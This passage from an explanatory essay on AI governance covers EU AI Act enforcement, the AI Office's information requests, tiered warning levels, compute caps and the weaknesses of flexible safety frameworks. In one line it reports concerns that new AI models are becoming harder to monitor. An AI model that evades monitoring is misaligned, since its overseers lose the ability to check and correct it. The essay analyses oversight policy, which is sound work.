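But the developer still chooses the tiers and decides what is acceptable. Much of the Code depends on the word "appropriate", which it defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. Uneven capability also makes it hard to tell which models are exempt from the security rules. A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of some downloadable model, but one that is worse at programming and better at biology is not clearly inferior or superior. A careless developer could choose the comparison that exempts its model.

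### Who checks the developers

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company with €10 billion in global turnover could be fined up to €300 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for one violation.

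The Commission has started by asking developers for information. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests on August 24, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November, according to Uuk, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred and how the companies had changed their practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

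The AI Office is also trying to limit clauses that let a company relax its safeguards because a competitor has been careless. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that in July the office told signatories to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Anthropic's first policy was stricter on this point than OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's current frameworks, stating that other companies' dangerous models did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous.

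It is less certain that the office can check what developers tell it. Uuk summarises an open letter whose signatories complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff in July.

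METR's study of Anthropic took about two and a half people eleven weeks. At that rate, 36 people could complete more than 60 such studies a year if they had METR's expertise and access and no other duties. However, each study would answer only one question about one company.

### Warning levels, smaller steps and caps

Developers and governments could also combine the designs by replacing one large threshold with several smaller ones. Anthropic has suggested earlier levels for automated research, with lighter duties, but has not adopted any. The table shows what a set of levels might look like, with illustrative duties.

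| Pace of AI progress compared with before | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| 1.25 times | Publish its best estimate and range every month |
| 1.5 times | Show all the evidence to an outside reviewer |
| 2 times | Finish its strictest security measures |
| 3 times | Wait before using each new model for research |

Even the low end of METR's range for Anthropic in October, 1.3, is above the first level, so people who accepted that range could have agreed that Anthropic should publish its estimate. They would still have argued about the higher levels, but less would have depended on each answer. The difference between 1.97 and 2 would have determined whether one of the four duties applied, whereas under a single threshold it determines whether all of them do.

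Smaller steps also reduce the pressure on staff, who can report that a model has reached the next level without threatening the company's future. But every level needs its own test, and a company could take the cheap measures promptly while fighting over the expensive ones. An outside body could decide when a model has reached each level. Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough. For now, it promises a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but not of whether its conclusions were right.

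Fixed dates and caps can remove the need to decide whether AI has reached a threshold. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, replaced a payment rule that depended on AGI with an end date and a cap on total payments. A fixed date works for payments because neither company is harmed if AI becomes dangerous before or after it. But a safeguard set for a fixed date could come too late if progress sped up.

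A cap on computing power is more useful for safety because it can slow progress. In Anthropic's example, if a cap stopped computing power from growing while algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would grow threefold a year instead of ninefold. A sixfold buffer would then last almost 20 months (log 6 ÷ log 3 = 1.63 years), about as long as Anthropic took to put its first stricter safeguards in place.

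The cap might also slow algorithmic progress, since researchers need computing power for experiments, but AI might speed up that progress enough to cancel the cap's benefit. A government would have to enforce the cap on every leading developer, at home and abroad. But it would not have to decide whether a particular model was dangerous before applying the cap.

### When flexibility becomes an excuse

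Critics of flexible plans object, with good evidence, that a company can keep revising its plan and never do anything difficult. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" for important actions like pausing development, and often promise to develop safeguards without specifying them. Some commitments weakened over time without a clear justification. The study concludes that the frameworks may be better at helping companies improve their own practices than at helping outsiders hold them to account. Similarly, nothing forced Britain's government to act on what it had learned from Exercise Cygnus.

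However, a company could obey every threshold in a rigid framework and still ignore a danger that the framework doesn't list. The study of company frameworks also found that most developers scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The frameworks would therefore benefit from more flexibility about which risks companies look for and stricter rules for how they respond.

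A partial solution is to let planners change a plan but require them to explain every change. The EU Code requires developers to record how and why they changed their frameworks. Regulators can compare the versions and ask why a tier moved, although the public may see only a summary. These records make it harder for a company to hide that it has weakened its plan, but they don't prevent it from doing so.

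A plan can also specify what happens if nobody makes a decision. The health agency might give its experts 30 days to agree on whether a signpost has appeared, and start expanding outbreak detection if they can't. The agency would sometimes spend money on a false alarm, but better outbreak detection is useful anyway. A developer is much less likely to accept a rule that halts its main product whenever experts disagree, so this method suits cheap safeguards better than long pauses.
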